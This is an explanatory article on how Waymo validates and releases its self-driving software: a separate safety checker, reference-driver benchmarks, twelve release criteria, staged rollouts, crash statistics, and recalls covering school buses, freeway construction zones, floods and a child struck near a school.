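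Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car, unlike a chatbot user, cannot start over after a mistake. A separate checker also gives engineers a specific requirement to test, such as a minimum gap, whereas it is hard to tell why an end-to-end network made a decision.

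Waymo's design partly addresses the objection about lost details. Its network passes detailed learned features from one part to the next, but also produces an explicit description of objects and roads for the checker. The policy can therefore use details that the checker does not receive. The checker still lacks those details, so developers still have to measure how often it intervenes wrongly. On balance, the case for a checker is strongest for simple physical limits, which seldom need interpretation, and weaker for traffic rules whose application depends on a police officer's gesture.

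### Comparing the car with a careful driver

Before a release, Waymo tests how the candidate software responds when other people cause a dangerous situation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes running the software through a set of simulated conflicts and measuring collisions and serious injuries. Some of these collisions are unavoidable, so the engineers need to know how well a good human driver would have done in the same conflicts.

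In the earlier cut-in example, an automated car travelling at 25 m/s needed a gap of 11.3 metres to avoid a vehicle that cut in at 15 m/s, so it avoids a collision if the gap is 15 metres. A human driver with the same brakes who takes 1 second to react, instead of the car's 0.3, needs 18.3 metres and hits the other vehicle at a closing speed of about 6 m/s.

NIEON, Waymo's established benchmark, models when an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict would react. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares Waymo's software with NIEON in reconstructions of fatal crashes. Across 16 conflicts, the software removed 93% of the serious injury risk and NIEON removed 84%. The software left less risk than NIEON in every conflict, although 16 are too few to represent everything that happens on the road.

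In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a more capable benchmark called ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD simulates a driver who forms expectations about other road users, updates them as the scene changes, and chooses actions that keep surprise low. It can brake, swerve or do both, and it can slow down before a conflict begins, for example when a car in the next lane starts to drift towards the line. In the cut-in example, ReD might therefore avoid a collision that a human model limited to late braking could not.

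This makes ReD the more demanding standard, provided it behaves like a real careful driver. Researchers can test whether it does, because Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence. The model runs without human annotation, so engineers can apply it to thousands of scenarios.

### Twelve release criteria

Avoiding collisions is only one of the conditions for release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses.

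| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the test for each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts caused by others, compared with a reference driver |
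| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and on the road |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
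| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring after release, with the option of suspending the service |

The changed prediction software would probably do well on impeded progress, because the car would spend less time behind the lorry. It might do worse on predicted collision risk. Waymo assesses that risk by combining real collisions and near misses with simulations of how they could have turned out.

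The people responsible for each method report to a steering committee of senior leaders, which recommends a decision to Waymo's Safety Board. The company sets the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked a deployment.

Using many criteria is sensible because each misses some problems. A car that drives illegally but hits nobody would do well on collision figures but should fail the criterion for following traffic rules. However, Favarò and colleagues do not publish the numerical targets, and Waymo's own staff decide whether to release. Outsiders therefore know which criteria the company uses but cannot check whether the results were good enough.

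### Releasing in stages

When approving a new version, the Safety Board can also restrict the version to certain roads and weather, and limit the share of the fleet that receives it and the total miles it may cover in each city.

These limits reduce the harm from a fault that nobody has found. Suppose the new version causes one crash in every 5 million miles. In October 2025, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo's fleet drove about 2 million miles a week. At that rate, the new version would cause an average of one crash every two and a half weeks if the whole fleet used it, compared with one every 50 weeks if 5% of the fleet did. But a small rollout also takes longer to reveal the fault, so a few weeks without such a crash are weak evidence that a version has no rare problems.

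A service in a new area goes through longer stages. Developers start on closed tracks, where they can set up traffic conflicts without endangering the public. They then drive on public roads with a safety driver, remove that driver within a limited area, and finally take passengers and expand the area. When Waymo applied to drive without a test driver in California, it had driven 5 million miles on public roads and was simulating more than a billion miles a year. CleanTechnica reports that Waymo is putting cars on Toronto's streets well before 2028, when it hopes to carry its first passengers there.

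Developers need separate evidence for each stage. A safety driver may take over before a mistake has consequences, which protects the public but hides how the car would have handled the situation. Waymo argues that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals problems that simulation and supervised driving obscure. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), if the company has not established that it is ready for a step, it delays the step and works on the problems first.

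Once the cars are on the road, Waymo uses their data in what it calls the outer learning loop. The Critic flags poor driving in the recordings, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data. For example, if drivers behind keep braking hard when the car pulls out from behind lorries, Waymo can use those recordings to create training examples in which the car waits. The corrected policy then goes through the simulator and the release criteria again.

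### The road record

Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026 with human driving in the same areas and period. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The figures include every crash of each type, whoever was at fault. Waymo's total has since reached 270 million driverless miles.

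Those miles are still weak evidence about deaths alone. At the 2013 American rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's test requires. The miles also come from many software versions.

Safety comparisons also depend on which human figures are used. Many minor human crashes never reach the police, while Waymo has to report its own to NHTSA. Uncorrected figures for minor crashes therefore make human drivers look too safe, and any correction relies on a disputable estimate. A comparison can also favor Waymo, because it can withdraw its cars from difficult weather or roads. A fair comparison has to leave out human driving in those conditions, and matching only the area and period does not guarantee this. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers,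 so beating it doesn't prove that the cars drive as well as a careful person.

These objections are unlikely to account for a difference as large as 94%. A more basic limitation is that the crash figures leave out dangerous or illegal driving that injured no one, and most of Waymo's recent recalls concern such driving.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the fault to a change like the one in the lorry example.

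Waymo's software already had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way, so the car moved on. Each part might have seemed reasonable in a separate test, but together they caused the car to move illegally.

The release had reached most of the fleet by mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations over about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles at 2 million miles a week. The fault itself was more frequent, since not every case led to a citation. Baidu drives 435,000 miles with each new version, and a test of that length would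 have had only about a 30% chance of producing an event as rare as these citations.

The cars had responded to the buses, so perception was not the main problem. No collision occurred, so a check for collisions alone would have approved the trajectories, but Waymo says its layer also checks traffic laws. Either the layer lacked a rule to wait for the bus, which made its safe set wrong, or it did not enforce the rule. Which of these happened is not clear from the recall report. A simulated test could have exposed the fault if it combined the new predictions with a bus that stayed still for long enough. The update stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for the bus.

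This did not end the incidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus while other vehicles passed it. The car prompted a remote employee to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered no, and the car drove past, as The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports. The car's perception was uncertain and the employee's answer was wrong, so neither a better policy nor more simulated traffic would have prevented the error unless the tests included mistakes by remote staff.

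Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Reuters reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. In response, Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This suggests improvement, but Waymo receives a citation only if someone notices and reports the car.

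### Closed freeway lanes

Freeway roadworks caused a longer series of failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

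The cars in a fleet run the same software, so a scene that misleads one can mislead every other car that reaches it, as when seven cars made the same mistake on the same day. Human drivers mostly do not have this risk.

Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first would be a perception failure. The second would mean the safe set wrongly included a closed lane as an escape route. The June update addressed both by improving recognition, changing the priorities and making the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Slowing down is useful because it does not require the software to identify the zone with certainty. Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

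Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo installed another update on 6 November, but three cars drove into coned-off lanes three days later. Another car briefly used the hard shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing the traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

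The resulting recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo is still working on a remedy. Nobody was hurt in the 11 autumn cases. The repeated failures suggest that the simulated construction zones, or the standard for passing them, did not represent real ones well enough. Until that is fixed, keeping off freeways is a very coarse way to define the safe set, but the car can reliably stay within it.

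### Floods, hand signals and a hidden child

Waymo used a similar restriction for floods. On faster roads, its cars could detect a lane that might be too deeply flooded to cross, slow down, and still drive into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists this as a defect. The software had detected the danger, so the failure was in the action it chose. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, which keeps the cars away from floods but does not teach them to handle one.

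A second recall in November 2026 followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). An instruction to stop still applies when the person who gave it is out of sight, so software that relies only on what is currently visible will handle this situation incorrectly. Waymo had completed its update by 6 November.

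A Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. NHTSA reports that the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Set-based prediction addresses this danger by assuming that a pedestrian may be hidden behind every such obstacle. If a child could appear 8 metres ahead, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in time only if it is travelling at 29 km/h or less. At 4 metres the limit is 19 km/h, and if a child could step out directly in front of the car, the car is safe only when stationary.

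Engineers therefore have to decide how suddenly to assume a hidden pedestrian could appear, and that decision determines how slowly every car passes a school. Waymo has not explained in its posts what its validation layer assumes. Federal investigators are examining the crash and may determine whether the car was going too fast given how much of its view was blocked.
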